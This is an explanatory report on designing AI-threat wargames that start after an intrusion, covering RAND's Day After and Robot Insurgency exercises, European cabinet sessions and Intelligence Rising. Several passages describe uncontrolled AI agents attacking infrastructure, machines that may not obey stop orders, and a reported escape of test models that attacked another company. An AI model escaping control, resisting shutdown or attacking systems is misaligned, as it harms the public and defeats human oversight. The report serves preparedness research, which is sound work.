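# Designing AI threat wargames that start after the intrusion

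## What these games are and where the method comes from

A wargame about an AI threat puts people in charge of responding to an invented emergency and follows what they decide. Some of these games start after the break-in. The designers tell the players that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, have already got into somebody's computer systems, and the players have to deal with what comes next. Researchers developed the method for nuclear crises in the early 1990s, adapted it to attacks on computer networks soon afterwards, and since 2025 have used it for AI.

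One turn of such a game might go like this. Of six players, four are managers of a fictional company that supplies scheduling software to 40 hospitals, one is a hospital director and one is an official from the health ministry. They read a one-page briefing, which says that AI agents have had unauthorised access to the company's systems for nine days. The agents can read and change appointment lists and operating-theatre bookings, and nobody knows who set them running. The group has 40 minutes to decide whether to disconnect the hospitals and whom to tell. After 15 minutes, the game staff hand over a note saying that a surgeon has found two patients missing from tomorrow's list and that no one at the hospital removed them. The official now wants all 40 hospitals cut off at once. The hospital director objects that her staff have not run a clinic on paper in ten years. Somebody asks how the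 agents got in, and the game staff reply that investigators won't have an answer today. The group votes to disconnect the hospitals with an hour's warning. The game staff work out how that decision affects the hospitals and the agents, and set the next turn two days later.

A *turn* is a stretch of play in which the players learn something and decide what to do about it. An *inject* is a piece of news or evidence that reaches the players during the game, such as the note about the surgeon. The *control team* runs the game, releases the injects and answers questions. *Adjudication* is working out what an action, such as the disconnection, achieved. The adjudicator may be a person, a panel, a set of rules or an AI, and may apply fixed rules or use judgement. The *adversary player* is whoever or whatever chooses the hostile side's actions. Here it was a script, since the missing patients were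 in the control team's folder before play began. A *run* is one complete play of the game by one group.

The word "wargame" is less settled. NATO defines it as a simulation of a military operation that uses specific rules, data, methods and procedures, and doesn't mention players. The British Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) says that no definition is generally accepted, but its preferred one requires that players' decisions and the course of events affect each other. This report follows that usage and takes a wargame to be a simulation without real forces or systems, in which players' decisions shape events and events shape later decisions.

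A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion of a written scenario, and the players' decisions may or may not change what happens next. If the control team would have opened the same envelope whether or not the six people disconnected the hospitals, the event was a tabletop exercise and not a wargame. Practitioners use these labels loosely. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI exercises run by the American research organisation RAND as tabletop exercises, and adds in a footnote that people also call them games.

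Technical exercises are different because they use real computers. In a live exercise such as NATO's Locked Shields, specialists defend working networks. In a penetration test, an organisation hires people to try to break into its systems and report the weaknesses they find. Schechter (2020) argues in *Wargaming Cyber Security* that both are valuable but neither is a wargame, because a cyber wargame is about human decisions, even when its subject is technical. A penetration test can show whether an outsider could reach the theatre bookings, but not whether the managers would warn the hospitals before they were sure.

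### Why designers leave the intrusion out

Abstracting the intrusion means stating that unauthorised access has occurred and what it allows, without playing or describing how anyone gained it. The hospital example does this in two sentences, one about the nine days and one about the bookings.

Designers mostly start after the intrusion because the question they want to answer isn't about how the agents got in. Suppose the sponsor wants to know who would have the authority to disconnect 40 hospitals, and how much evidence that person would demand first. The answer depends on what the agents can do now and how confident anybody is about it, and rarely on which weakness let them in. If the route does affect a decision, the control team can state the relevant part as a fact ("the way in is still open") and leave out the rest. Schechter advises designers more generally to pick out the elements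 of cyberspace that the game's objective needs and represent little else, though he admits that this is hard in practice. His example is a healthcare company testing its plan for a cyber incident. The company's networks probably belong in the game, but the designer still has to decide how much detail to give them and whether to include its software vendors or its employees' phones.

Starting after the intrusion also saves experts' and players' time. To play an intrusion realistically, a control team needs people who know how to carry one out, people who know how to stop one, and an adjudicator who can judge whether each step would have worked. Such people are scarce, and the hospital director has nothing to do while they argue. Players' time is even scarcer. In the Ministry of Defence's comparison of methods, wargames are cheap to set up but take many hours of decision-makers' time. An exercise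 that has senior officials for two hours cannot use the first hour for a contest between engineers.

Playing out the intrusion would also create an information hazard, which is true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. Experts will find the intrusion convincing only if its steps would work, and steps that would work against an invented scheduling company might well work against a real one. The control team would have to write those steps into briefing papers, explain them to a roomful of people and keep them in the notes. Telling players only that the intruder has access avoids most of this risk, and they lose little because their job starts after the intrusion.

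The price is that nobody can learn from such a game whether the intrusion was likely, or even possible. The designers put it there.

### From Kriegsspiel to "The Day After"

Modern wargaming began in Prussia in the 1820s, when an officer named von Reiswitz and his son wrote instructions for representing tactical manoeuvres as a *Kriegsspiel*, or war game. In 1824 they showed it to General von Muffling, chief of the Prussian General Staff, who said "This is not a game! This is training for war!" and recommended it to the whole army. Other countries copied the Prussians, and over the next two centuries most armed forces came to use some form of wargame for training and planning.

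In 1905, the British Major General Grierson gamed a war between Germany and France in detail instead of abstracting it. The game took five months, with the planning done in real time. The Admiralty had expected to carry the army across the Channel in seven days with 42 vessels. In the game, only 22 vessels were operating by the tenth day, the crossing took 34 days, and Germany won before British help could make a difference. Grierson would have missed this if he had simply stated that the army had landed, which is why designers can safely stipulate only what they are not trying to find out.

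In RAND's "Day After" exercises of the early 1990s, Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993, *"The Day After..." Study*) examined how the people around American defence policy would respond if a new nuclear power used its weapons. They wrote four scenarios, set in the former Soviet Union, the Middle East, Korea and South Asia, and put 239 people through at least one of them. They rejected a literature review because it would have captured only the people who publish, interviews because they would have taken too long, and a questionnaire because it would have given falsely precise results from a non-random sample. They also rejected a two-sided game, with one team playing the United States and another the new nuclear power. The games might each have gone a different way, which would have made the groups' policies hard to compare, and running them would have distracted the researchers from watching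 the players. So they wrote the nuclear attack into the scenario and gave every group the same one. Their objection to a live opponent also applies to playing out an intrusion, because if one group's defenders keep the agents out and another's do not, the two groups no longer face the same decision.

Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, traces the name to *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about the aftermath of a nuclear war. The film drew 100 million American viewers, and Lawson argues that RAND built on its success.

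In 1995 the Pentagon office responsible for command, control, communications and intelligence commissioned RAND to apply the format to what people then called information warfare. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes the resulting exercise, "The Day After... in Cyberspace", in full. The scenario was a crisis around the year 2000 in which Iran threatens Saudi Arabia and attacks American and Saudi information systems. The designers preferred it to a confrontation with China partly because they could start from a structure they had tested in the nuclear work and players already knew the Persian Gulf. The exercise went through six versions between January and June, with more than 170 participants, including four-star officers and chief executives of information-systems companies. With each version, the designers increased the network attacks and reduced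 the conventional fighting. Players encountered the attacks as events in the world, such as cash machines failing and CNN losing its signal in the samples published in Nextgov's *Geography no safeguard against information warfare* (1996).

### The format, step by step

A Day After exercise in the 1995 format takes about four hours. A group of eight to ten people, led by a chairman, plays the senior advisers to a national leader, usually the American president, in the hurried meeting before the formal one. Two or more groups normally work through the same material in parallel and compare results after each step.

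The first step is "the day of". The group reads a situation report on a crisis in which something important has just changed and an opponent is threatening to use its weapons, in this case the means to attack networks. The group then revises a draft memo to the president that sets out the issues and options, and agrees on recommendations where it can. The second step, "the day after", is set later in the same crisis. The opponent has now used the weapons in earnest, and the group receives a new situation report and draft memo. In the third step, "the day before", the players return to the present or near future and ask what policies, institutions, research or intelligence work could make such a crisis less likely or less damaging. Molander and colleagues put this step last so that players would draw up their agenda while the problems from the first two steps were fresh in their minds.

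In the hospital example, the managers might first learn of the access and a threat to use it. They would then face a morning when the theatre lists at a dozen hospitals are wrong. Finally, they would go back a year and ask what the supply contracts should have required, and whether anyone should have practised running a clinic on paper.

In a Day After exercise, the second crisis arrives regardless of what the group advised in the first, so by the test given earlier it is a tabletop exercise, although its designers borrowed from gaming. The players also start from a memo somebody else drafted. They can rewrite it, but the designers have already suggested what the issues are.

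The benefit is that the groups' answers can be compared. Seven teams each worked through the version of 3 June 1995. One question was whether the country should set up a "minimum essential information infrastructure", the smallest set of systems it would need to keep functioning under attack. Team B thought the idea neither feasible nor affordable. Team C, which otherwise wanted limited government involvement, thought it necessary and would have given the job to the Defense Department. Since both teams had read the same papers, the difference must have come from the people in the room and how their discussion went.

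### The same format for AI

RAND revived the format for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term that commonly means AI able to do any intellectual task at least as well as a human. Predd, Chessen and Smith published the first report in the new series, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, in October 2025. Smith and colleagues, whose own scenario begins with a massive cyberattack of unknown origin, acknowledge drawing on the older method and describe what they changed.

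| | The Day After... in Cyberspace (1995) | Day After AGI exercises (from 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About four hours | Two hours, with no preparation |
| Group | 8 to 10 people and a chairman | 10 to 16 people and a facilitator |
| Setting | About five years ahead | 12 to 18 months ahead |
| First step | A crisis in which the opponent brandishes its weapons | An AI crisis already unfolding |
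| Second step | The aftermath of their use | The same crisis, usually worse, sometimes just different |
| Looking back | A full third step | Questions at the end of the second turn; in some runs, a discussion of prevention |
| Product | A revised memo to the president | Recommendations to the president and a notetaker's record |

The shorter format makes it practical to repeat an exercise with many different audiences, which the researchers wanted because so much about AGI is uncertain. Rich Girven of RAND counts 52 runs across nine scenarios in about a year, and more than 1,400 player hours, which works out at 13 or 14 people a run. The number of runs is now in the hundreds, according to the page for RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*. Not all the scenarios concern attacks on computer networks. In Two Moonshots, as Girven summarises it, China sets out to reach AGI within twelve months and an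 American company claims to have reached it already. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an exercise about biological threats. The shorter format drops most of the third step, which the 1990s designers relied on for their recommendations.

Girven describes the aim as preparedness, not prediction. Lawson is more suspicious. Writing in October 2026, after the news outlet Axios reported that AI companies were rehearsing for "the day after" a major attack, he accepts that contingency planning is worth doing. But he objects that such scenarios are also meant to persuade Congress, and that news media then treat them as evidence of the threat. He adds that RAND's scenario writers in the 1990s imagined devastating Iranian cyberattacks, whereas in the actual war with Iran in 2026 cyberattacks had so far been the least effective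 of Iran's responses.

The record of the 1995 exercise partly supports him. Molander and colleagues admit that they deliberately packed the most severe threats they had found into one short period. RAND's *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace*, a brief on the same exercise, reports that participants took the danger far more seriously the longer they debated it. We would expect that of people who had spent four hours in a worst-case scenario, and it shows very little about how likely that scenario was. The teams' disagreement over who in government should take charge is better evidence, because the designers had not written the answer into the scenario.

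## What published AI crisis exercises did and found

RAND's Robot Insurgency is closer to the hospital example than any other AI exercise with published results. Its players also learn of an attack that has already happened, and they have to give advice before anybody can explain it. RAND ran the two-hour exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. RAND wanted to know how the American government should prepare for large cyberattacks by AI agents, whether a state controls the agents or nobody does.

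The players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet members and agency heads who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. In the first turn, a cyberattack has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies across the United States. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and intelligence reports describe similar attacks worldwide. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players discuss what to do, starting from options that their fictional staffs have prepared.

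The second turn takes place a week later. Investigators have confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems around the world and have begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals. The players advise the president again.

The premise is less far-fetched than it was in 2025. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The Long Game Project has since used the incident for an exercise.

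### Who advised the imaginary president

Each run of Robot Insurgency had between 11 and 14 players. Smith and colleagues count 50 seats across the four runs, 17 filled by current or former government people and 33 by analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied widely between runs. The first group had 12 analysts and two people with government experience. In the third, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. All 11 players in the fourth were current or former officials, and three of them had been senior enough to count as principals.

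A view shared by groups this different is unlikely to be a quirk of one profession. But only the fourth run resembled a real meeting of this kind. Smith and colleagues often report how many runs raised a point but not which ones, so a reader can't tell whether the officials worried about different things from the junior analysts.

RAND also made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs to sharpen the discussion. Smith and colleagues mention the changes in a footnote but don't list them. Such revisions are sensible, but they make the runs harder to compare. Two Robot Insurgency groups might have disagreed because RAND had reworded an option, which could not have been the reason the June 1995 teams disagreed.

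### What the players couldn't settle

Players in every run argued about who had attacked. If it was China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted a forceful response, including steps to forestall Chinese moves around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks before the AI agents spread. The players thought it would be very hard to mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation in the same week, so they asked for a much faster way to attribute attacks. They also wanted to know whether an attack by an AI agent was deliberate or an accident.

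The players were bound to discuss attribution, because the designers had withheld the culprit's identity and put the question on the agenda. Their reasons for caring about it, and how they responded to not knowing, are more informative. They looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, or isolating data centres that might be compromised. The managers in the hospital example could likewise print tomorrow's theatre lists, which helps whether a criminal gang controls the agents or nobody does.

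The players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses and towards preventive measures that were themselves disruptive.

The most obvious preventive measure was to shut down machines that the attackers might use. Every group wanted to do this but doubted that the government could. The players did not want to shut down everything, but they couldn't say which systems were most at risk. They thought a targeted shutdown would require an inventory of the machines in use and the cooperation of the companies that make and run them, including some abroad. Some players suggested building physical off switches into the machines, since a compromised machine might not obey an order to stop. Two groups that discussed introducing such switches in advance raised concerns about security and civil rights.

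When the players tried to decide which infrastructure to unplug first, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. Smith and colleagues list the defence, state, treasury and commerce departments and the intelligence agencies as the places from which they invited current officials, but not Homeland Security. The knowledge the players lacked may therefore exist elsewhere, and someone who works on infrastructure protection might have answered the question quickly.

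The players said they would need a plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems no matter who had attacked, and that the United States had not done the thinking needed to make one. In the second turn, every group wanted to strike back at the agents, but nobody was sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Every group also recommended large-scale coordination with companies and foreign governments, but Smith and colleagues report that only one pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telecommunications needed for it. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and could not agree. Some players would have encouraged civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed.

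Some of the wishes on the published list are inferences rather than direct requests from players. RAND's notetakers recorded capabilities and plans that the discussion seemed to imply as well as those players asked for, and analysts then reviewed the notes.

Other scenarios in the series produced similar results. RAND ran Two Moonshots six times, according to Girven. The players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which Predd and colleagues explain depended on what each player meant by AGI. Shenk and colleagues ran the biological scenario ten times with 119 players, whose recommendations depended partly on whether AI merely adds to existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally. Exercises like these are good at finding the disputed fact on which the advice depends, but they don't settle it.

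### Three European cabinets

RAND Europe ran exercises in the same format in Germany, the Netherlands and France with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on one session in each country. At each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a Cabinet so that they would get practical experience of the problems that AI risks might create for a government.

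The crisis concerns FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer the state has publicly backed and funded. Criminals are using the model for cyberattacks on a large scale. In the second turn, a competing open-weight model appears with equivalent capabilities and few safeguards. People can download it and run it on their own computers, so any influence the government had over FlowGPT's developer no longer helps much.

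Here the officials knew that criminals were behind the attacks, but the developer was their own national champion. Acting against it meant admitting that the government had failed and damaging a company it considered a strategic asset. A Robot Insurgency group could not have argued over this, because its scenario included no such company. The designers of the hospital example could create a similar conflict by making the health ministry a shareholder in the scheduling supplier.

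Shamir and colleagues say that six issues dominated the discussions, although they list seven:

- when AI-enabled attacks become a national crisis
- how to deal with a developer the state has supported
- how to manage a model's risks when nobody can evaluate them reliably
- how to prevent misuse of open-weight models
- how to protect critical infrastructure
- how to use the crisis to improve institutions
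- how much threat intelligence to share, and whether to share it only with close allies or also with possible adversaries

The finding about crisis thresholds has the best support, because the researchers could watch officials without an agreed trigger spend their time debating what they were facing when they could have been responding to it. The officials also had no independent way to assess FlowGPT and had to rely on the developer's account of its risks. That dependence was part of the scenario, but the officials came up with the remedy themselves. They proposed that governments attach conditions to public funding and procurement so that developers would have to share more.

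Other conclusions are the officials' opinions, which the exercise didn't test. Shamir and colleagues report that international negotiations were too slow for the crisis, and that specific advice to the most exposed organisations was more useful than broad warnings or silence. But the players were all members of one Cabinet, so none of them represented a foreign government that could delay an answer or a hospital that could ignore a warning. The opinions are still worth recording because senior officials have experience of both negotiations and warnings.

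### What a second turn written in advance rules out

Robot Insurgency and the European sessions both follow the Day After format in fixing the second turn in advance. A Robot Insurgency group that advised mobilising against China would have received the same update as one that advised telephoning Beijing. In the European sessions, the open-weight competitor arrived in all three countries, whatever each Cabinet wanted to do about FlowGPT. Nobody adjudicated the players' decisions, and the players never faced the consequences of their first answers.

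These exercises therefore can't show whether any decision would have worked. The players may be right that the government needs a way to carry out targeted shutdowns, but nobody worked out whether a shutdown would have stopped the agents, how many people it would have harmed, or whether China would have cooperated after a week of American military preparations. The exercises also can't show how leaders behave when their own mistake has made a crisis worse, because the designers had already decided how it would get worse. And players didn't have to face the consequences of their advice. A player who proposes an electromagnetic pulse weapon might be less keen if the next briefing covered the hospitals that had lost power as a result.

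Smith and colleagues propose running the scenario again with players who have a tool for rapid attribution, or with better-protected infrastructure. Comparing those groups with the earlier ones would show whether either one changes the advice players give. To learn whether the new advice led to a better outcome, RAND would also need someone to decide what happened after the players gave it.

Intelligence Rising, an older game about competition to build advanced AI, has a facilitator who decides the results of the players' actions. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games and almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had eight to 12 players in four teams. Two teams play governments, usually those of the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn, every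 team chooses up to two actions of its own invention and divides up its research effort without knowing what the others have chosen. The facilitator then resolves all the teams' choices at once, using judgement, dice and each team's scores for military, cyber and diplomatic strength. The next turn starts from the result.

Intelligence Rising begins before any crisis or intrusion, but players can order break-ins and suffer from them during the game. For example, a government team might secretly declare that it is stealing a company's AI model. The facilitator then decides whether the theft succeeds, using the team's cyber score as a guide, and nobody has to describe how the thieves got in.

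Theft of AI models or research secrets was one of the most common events across the games. Teams that neglected security often discovered near the end that a rival had stolen what they had spent the game building. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Companies tended to stress safety to governments but neglect it in their own research. Games usually ended better when the states cooperated. A game must keep track of neglected precautions for a facilitator to see one lead to a disaster three turns later.

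These findings depend heavily on the facilitators and the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators sometimes resolved the same kind of action differently, for example when a government tried to nationalise a company. The three facilitators had also designed the game, and they wrote the paper with a fourth person. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, and otherwise relied largely on memory in a structured group discussion. Most games included players who already knew a lot about AI, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be concerned about AI risk.

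One of their main conclusions is that governments struggle to keep up with companies. But they had designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. Players missed that chance in most games, so the finding reflects both the players' choices and the rules. The thefts are open to the same doubt, because players will learn to steal if a facilitator lets most thefts succeed.

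### Two exercises with thinner records

Many exercises have little public documentation. The AI companies' own rehearsals, which Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, are private. Two exercises in and around Washington have only short public accounts.

In *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, describes a simulation it ran on 8 April 2025 alongside a symposium at Johns Hopkins University. The players received ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI company might have lost control of a system. They then saw signs of foreign interference, followed by weaknesses in infrastructure and hints that China might have achieved AGI. Some players represented American bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, and others represented foreign powers, including China. In Robot Insurgency,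 by contrast, players discussed China but nobody represented it.

Having people play China could have shown whether an American approach would get a helpful reply. The institute doesn't report what the Chinese side did, how many people took part or who decided what their actions achieved. It concludes that current arrangements for crisis response may not suit the speed and ambiguity of AI threats. That may well be true, but readers can't trace this conclusion to anything that happened in the simulation.

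In June 2024, the branch of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) that works with private companies hosted a tabletop exercise. Axios reported in *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* that more than 50 experts, including staff from Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir, spent four hours at Microsoft's offices in Virginia. They worked through a cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system so that CISA could see how the organisations would share information and coordinate their response. CISA did not disclose the incident at the time but has since published scenario material from this series of exercises.

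A CISA official told Axios that the exercise had helped the agency work out whom to contact at the companies when something goes wrong, and helped the companies work out whom to contact in government. This result was modest but useful, and an exercise doesn't need an adjudicator to produce it. If nobody in the room knows whom to call at OpenAI, that gap is real whatever the fictional attackers do next.

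| Exercise | Question | Starting point | Players per run | Runs | Who decided outcomes | Did first-turn decisions change the second turn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency (2025) | How should the US government respond to a huge cyberattack by AI agents? | The attack has killed 26 people and nobody knows who did it | 11 to 14 | 4 | Nobody | No |
| RAND Europe and partners (2026) | How would a Cabinet handle criminal misuse of a model the state has backed? | Criminals are already using the model for attacks | 15 to 20 | 3 | Nobody | No |
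| Institute for Security and Technology (2025) | How do agencies respond to an AI emergency when intelligence is uncertain? | An AI company may have lost control of a system | Not given | 1 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Intelligence Rising (2020 to 2024) | How might a race to build advanced AI unfold? | The race is under way, with no crisis yet | Usually 8 to 12 | 43 | A facilitator, with dice | Yes |
| US government tabletop (2024) | How would government and companies share information about an AI incident? | An incident involves an AI-enabled system | More than 50 | 1, plus a later follow-up | Unclear | Unclear |

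### The missing plan

Players in several of these exercises complained that they had no plan to follow. The Robot Insurgency groups wanted a plan for shutting down compromised systems, and the European officials wanted thresholds for when to act. Peter Huang, who attended the Institute for Security and Technology's simulation, said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of its contingencies, and that it seemed impossible to write one that would cover them all.

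RAND set out to learn which plans the government still needed to write, so its players were likely to name some. But whether a plan exists is a matter of fact, and an official who has held the relevant job is in a position to know. The 11 officials in the fourth Robot Insurgency run are therefore more reliable sources on this point than the nine junior analysts in the third, although asking the agencies directly would be quicker than running an exercise.

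A tabletop exercise is better suited to testing a plan. CISA used lessons from its June 2024 exercise to draft a playbook for AI security incidents, then tested the draft in a second exercise with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. Smith and colleagues suggest a similar approach for later RAND runs, in which players would look for flaws in finished playbooks.

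## Choosing the question and deciding what to leave out

Whether an exercise should look for missing plans or test finished ones depends on what its sponsor wants to know, and sponsors often begin with a worry instead of a question. Suppose a health ministry fears that AI agents could bring its hospitals to a standstill. Whether the agents could do this is a question for security engineers. Estimating how many operations the hospitals would cancel calls for a model of theatre bookings. In War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* (2016), Elizabeth Bartels, who designs games at RAND, offers sponsors the rule of thumb that a wargame isn't the best way to get a number. A lawyer can probably establish in an afternoon whether the ministry may order a supplier to disconnect its customers.

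A wargame is useful for finding out what people would do if they had to act before any of these experts reported back. To turn the worry into such a question, the designers can ask the ministry who would have to make a decision, what the choices would be, and what the ministry would do differently once it knew the answer. In the hospital example, the ministry wants to draft an agreement with its suppliers about emergencies, so its question becomes who orders the disconnection and when somebody tells the public.

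To fit that question, the designers keep the agents' nine days of access and specify who can end it. The scheduling supplier can disconnect all 40 hospitals remotely, and each hospital can cut its own connection. The ministry can pressure either of them, but nobody has agreed whether it can give them orders. The designers leave this unsettled on purpose. If the briefing put the supplier's chief executive in charge, the players would only repeat the answer the ministry had given them. A notetaker records who gives the order, what evidence that person asks for first, and how much game time passes before anyone makes a public statement.

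A sponsor may prefer a broader question, such as what problems an intrusion like this would cause. Bartels advises sponsors to agree with the designer early on how broad the question should be, because broad questions tend to produce subjects for further study and focused ones produce more specific hypotheses.

### What each purpose needs from the intrusion

Appleget, Kline and Burks sort wargames by who benefits. Educational and experiential games prepare their players, while analytic games produce findings for a sponsor. Bartels later divided games that inform policy into four types, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise. System exploration games are used to draw out how experts think a problem works. Alternative conditions games are used to compare players' decisions under different circumstances. Innovation games are used to find new options, and evaluation games to judge players'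 actions against a standard. A designer who starts after the intrusion will usually want to discover issues, compare options, test a plan or train people, and what the intrusion must provide depends on which of these purposes the game serves.

If the game is meant to discover issues, the designers can leave the intrusion fairly vague, because the players' questions are part of the result. If the hospital director's first question is whether the agents can see patients' diagnoses, the ministry has learned what hospitals will want to know. The designers need players from several professions and a control team that writes down the questions it can't answer. Most of RAND's AI exercises are of this kind.

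Comparing options requires much more discipline. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) describes games that armed forces use to choose between a few types of equipment. The organisers tightly control the scenario and repeat it many times to quantify the differences. A ministry might compare a rule that lets the supplier disconnect hospitals on its own authority with one that requires the ministry's consent. Half the groups would play under each rule, and all would face the same nine days, access and injects. The small changes that RAND made between runs of Robot Insurgency would invalidate such a comparison.

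If a wargame is meant to test a plan, the intrusion has to make the plan's provisions hard to apply. For example, if a draft tells the supplier to disconnect hospitals "when patient safety is at risk", the players need a fact that makes it debatable whether this condition has been met, such as two patients missing from a surgeon's list. The designers should therefore read the plan before they write the scenario and mark every point where it leaves someone a choice. *AI and Wargaming* describes military games that take a single plan and replay it from such points.

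In training, the main danger is that people learn something false. Bartels warns in an article on teaching games that play can deeply reinforce a wrong lesson, and recommends follow-up activities to correct it. Schechter gives the example of a game in which cyber operations are always catastrophically effective, which may lead players to believe that real ones are too. The intrusion should also look the way it would in the trainee's own job. A ward manager, for example, would see an operating theatre list with the wrong names on it.

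Sponsors sometimes have another purpose, which is to build consensus or teamwork, or to convince outsiders of their position. Rubel's *Then What?* calls this influence, and Lawson suspects that RAND's scenarios are meant for it. Designers should find out early whether they are working on an influence game, because a sponsor who wants to persuade a finance ministry will favour the most frightening intrusion available.

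### Four ways to put an intrusion into a game

Rubel, a former chairman of the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, lists three ways designers can bring any matter into a game: simulate it, represent it with a rule, or have people talk about it. Designers can also stipulate its effect, as in the hospital example.

Spey and Rogozinski (2024), in *A Novel Model of Cyber Combat*, show what simulating an intrusion involves. They built their computer model at CNA, an American research organisation, with funding from the Navy. Each side sends teams into the other's network. One countdown timer stands for the work of getting in, and another for the work of reaching a target once inside. At every step of the clock, the defender's tools might detect the intruder. The chance that all *n* tools miss it is

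$$P(\text{missed}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{w}\right)$$

where *d<sub>i</sub>* is the chance that tool *i* detects an intruder in one step and *w* is how hard the intruder's weapon is to detect. With five tools that each have a 10 per cent chance, an intruder with *w* = 1 lasts two or three steps on average. With *w* = 100, it lasts about 200. Spey and Rogozinski accordingly found that intruders achieve nothing unless they are several orders of magnitude better at hiding than the defenders are at finding them.

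The computer plays the same conflict hundreds or thousands of times to produce a distribution of outcomes. Researchers can then compare policies, such as ejecting an intruder on detection or watching it first to limit the damage. Spey and Rogozinski partly validated the model by comparing the duration of its intrusions with public data on real ones, and found the same distributions.

The ministry could learn from such a model whether immediate disconnection beats waiting, given certain odds. It couldn't learn whether the supplier's managers would dare to disconnect, because the users fix each side's strategy before the model starts and those strategies don't change during the run. The model also leaves out the technical route of the intrusion. A "weapon" may be elaborate malware or the login for a legitimate account, and the calculation is the same. Spey and Rogozinski left out the difference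 because a commander at the level they were studying cares whether the intrusion succeeds and how long it takes.

Points and cards require fewer resources. In *Playing the Future*, Curry (2026) describes a British military game that gives each side a stock of "cyber points". Reconnaissance takes one point and disabling an air-defence radar takes three. Curry thinks players learn only a little from this and prefers cards that describe each capability under ten headings. Only one heading, the "delivery vector", concerns how the attacker gets access. The others include how likely the defenders are to notice, whether the capability would survive discovery, how long it would last and whom else it might harm.

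Both rely on numbers that are hard to source. Kollars and Schechter (2021), in *Pathologies of obfuscation*, point out that wargamers have broadly agreed figures for conventional weapons but none for cyber tools, because companies and governments each hold part of the data and the technology keeps changing. A card with a 60 per cent chance of success looks precise, and players will plan around it. Reddie, Booth and colleagues (2023), in *Wargames as Data*, raise a similar worry about Island Intercept, a game about Taiwan in which players choose from cards with costs and likelihoods of success. They note that the details on the cards may shape players' choices in ways that don't carry over to real life.

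Still, rules and cards let players miss an intrusion, which designers sometimes need. Curry recounts a 2025 game about a war between North and South Korea. The South and its allies had read about earlier North Korean attacks that flooded networks with traffic, and the North hinted that it could do little else. It then activated malware already inside South Korean and Japanese military servers. The defenders could have found it by spending an action on a search and rolling well, but they weren't looking. If the designers had announced the malware at the start, nobody would have discovered how easily the defenders could be misled.

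The largest example of stipulating an effect is the wargame in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023). Its 580 players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of an invented state in a crisis with a comparable nuclear-armed rival. The researchers randomly assigned each team one of four conditions: a way into the computer systems through which the rival controlled its nuclear weapons, a weakness in the team's own systems, both, or neither. They lacked the technical data to say how likely such an attack was to work, but they could study how people behave when they believe it might.

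Teams with a weakness in their own systems did not rush to use nuclear weapons first, contrary to what many scholars had feared. But they were more willing to let lower commanders or automated systems launch the weapons, which makes an accident more likely. Teams with a way into the rival's systems became overconfident and planned more aggressive attacks on its arsenal. These findings about decisions depend on the premise that a state could get into such a system. If no state ever could, they would show how people react to a false belief.

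Discussion needs the least preparation. Rubel reports that in a series of games on deterrence, the Naval War College had cyber experts advise the umpires on how cyber operations might affect each move. This allows more nuance than a rule, but it depends on having the right expert. Kollars and Schechter found that cyber specialists tend to know one part of the field well. A control team may therefore pay for a group of specialists it never consults, or have to make up data on the spot.

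For the ministry's question, the designers would do best to treat the access as given and keep one security specialist available to answer technical questions they didn't foresee.

### A test for each detail

Once the designers have decided to stipulate the intrusion, they still have to choose which details to include. For each detail, they can ask whether a different value would change a decision under study. To find out, they write down two plausible values, describe both to someone who does the player's job in real life, and ask what that person would do in each case. If the answers are the same, they can leave the detail out.

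The table applies the test to the hospital example. Its values are only for the comparison, since designers choose the values for play later.

| Detail | Two values to compare | What might change |
|---|---|---|
| Access held | The agents can read theatre lists, or can also alter them | A surgeon can work from a list that an intruder has read, but not from one an intruder may have altered |
| Duration | One hour, or nine days | After an hour, staff can restore this morning's copy. After nine days, the copies may be wrong too and patients may already have come to harm |
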